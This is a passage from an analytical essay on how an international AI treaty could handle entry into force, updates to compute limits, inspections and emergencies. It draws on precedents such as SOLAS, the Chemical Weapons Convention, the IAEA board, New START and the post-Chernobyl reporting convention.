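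But the treaty could not take effect until 44 named states with nuclear technology had ratified it, and several of them never have. Supporters had avoided a veto at adoption, but any of the named states could still block the treaty by not ratifying it. The drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice. Requiring every capable state to ratify would let any one of them stop the treaty, but without that requirement the treaty may bind everyone except the state whose restraint matters most. The drafters could let the treaty take effect early for a trial period, after which any member could leave if a named state had still not joined.

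### Updating technical limits

Technical limits are the part of an AI agreement least suited to consensus, because they need regular updates. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, after two years a run at the limit would produce a model that needed nine times as much computation when the limit was set. If the parties deadlocked, the limit would stay the same while the models it allowed became more capable, so a state that wanted looser limits could get them by refusing every update.

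Several treaties avoid this through tacit acceptance, under which a technical change takes effect unless enough members object. Under the 1974 convention on the safety of ships, known as SOLAS, two thirds of the governments voting can adopt a technical amendment. It then takes effect unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Governments introduced the procedure because amendments to the previous convention had stalled when too few parties accepted them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter version, in which a technical change recommended by the Executive Council passes only if no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the full conference decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote.

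Even these procedures may be slow for AI.

| Procedure | Usual minimum time | Growth in time horizon at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | 6 months | about 3 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, technical change | about 9 months | about 6 times |
| SOLAS, technical amendment | 18 months | 32 times |

Another weakness of tacit acceptance is that a government that objects to a SOLAS amendment in time is not bound by it. That is tolerable for rules on lifeboats, but an AI limit might be useless if the objecting country were a leading AI developer. An AI version of the tonnage clause, based on shares of the world's computing power, would account for this by giving the largest powers more weight, but it might also let the United States block amendments by itself.

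Negotiators could instead write a falling limit into the founding text. If the cap on training compute dropped by two thirds each year, it would roughly keep pace with the estimated improvement in algorithms, and members could stop the reductions only by consensus. Deadlock would leave the schedule in place, just as it lets rulings stand under the WTO's reverse rule. But if progress in algorithms slowed, a single member could block the others from loosening a limit that had become needlessly tight.

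### Ordering inspections

A body that needs consensus to order an inspection will rarely inspect a member that has something to hide, because few governments would vote to have their own laboratories searched. Scher and colleagues' draft appears to have this problem, since its Council must approve challenge inspections and takes active decisions by consensus. The draft partly compensates by letting the United States and China gather their own evidence.

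The draft models its Council on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but none of that board's 35 members has a veto. Each has one vote. Under Article VI of the agency's statute, a simple majority of those voting decides most questions, while the budget needs two thirds. The board usually seeks consensus and votes when it can't reach one. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia both voted against the finding, and either could have blocked it under a consensus rule.

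A state that is outvoted can still restrict inspectors' access, however. After the IAEA's board voted in 2006 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, Iran withdrew the extra access it had been giving inspectors voluntarily. The IAEA is also a weak precedent for inspecting the leading powers. The five nuclear-armed states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection, whereas an AI agreement would have to start with the leading powers' laboratories.

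Two other arrangements look more promising because nobody has to approve each inspection. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections continued until the pandemic interrupted them in 2020, and Russia later refused to let inspectors return. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request a challenge inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No party requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing. Combining the two would give the leading AI states a yearly quota of inspections and let inspections prompted by an accusation go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop them, so no single government could lawfully block an inspection.

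### Responding to emergencies

In an emergency, there would be no time to convene a conference. Scher and colleagues would let the Director-General lower the limits on training immediately if inaction posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, so either founding member could end it by withholding consent. Keeping the restriction until the Council agreed to lift it would be safer if the danger were real, but it would let one official and one government shut down another country's industry indefinitely. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept that. If the Council had more members, it could extend an emergency limit by majority vote for a few months at a time.

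States can carry out a duty to warn others without making a joint decision. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that might affect their neighbours, and it took effect a month later. They were frightened, the subject was narrow, and reporting took away little of their control over their own reactors. A similar duty to report serious AI incidents is probably the easiest part of an agreement to adopt by consensus, and the American and Chinese governments already have a channel they could use to begin.
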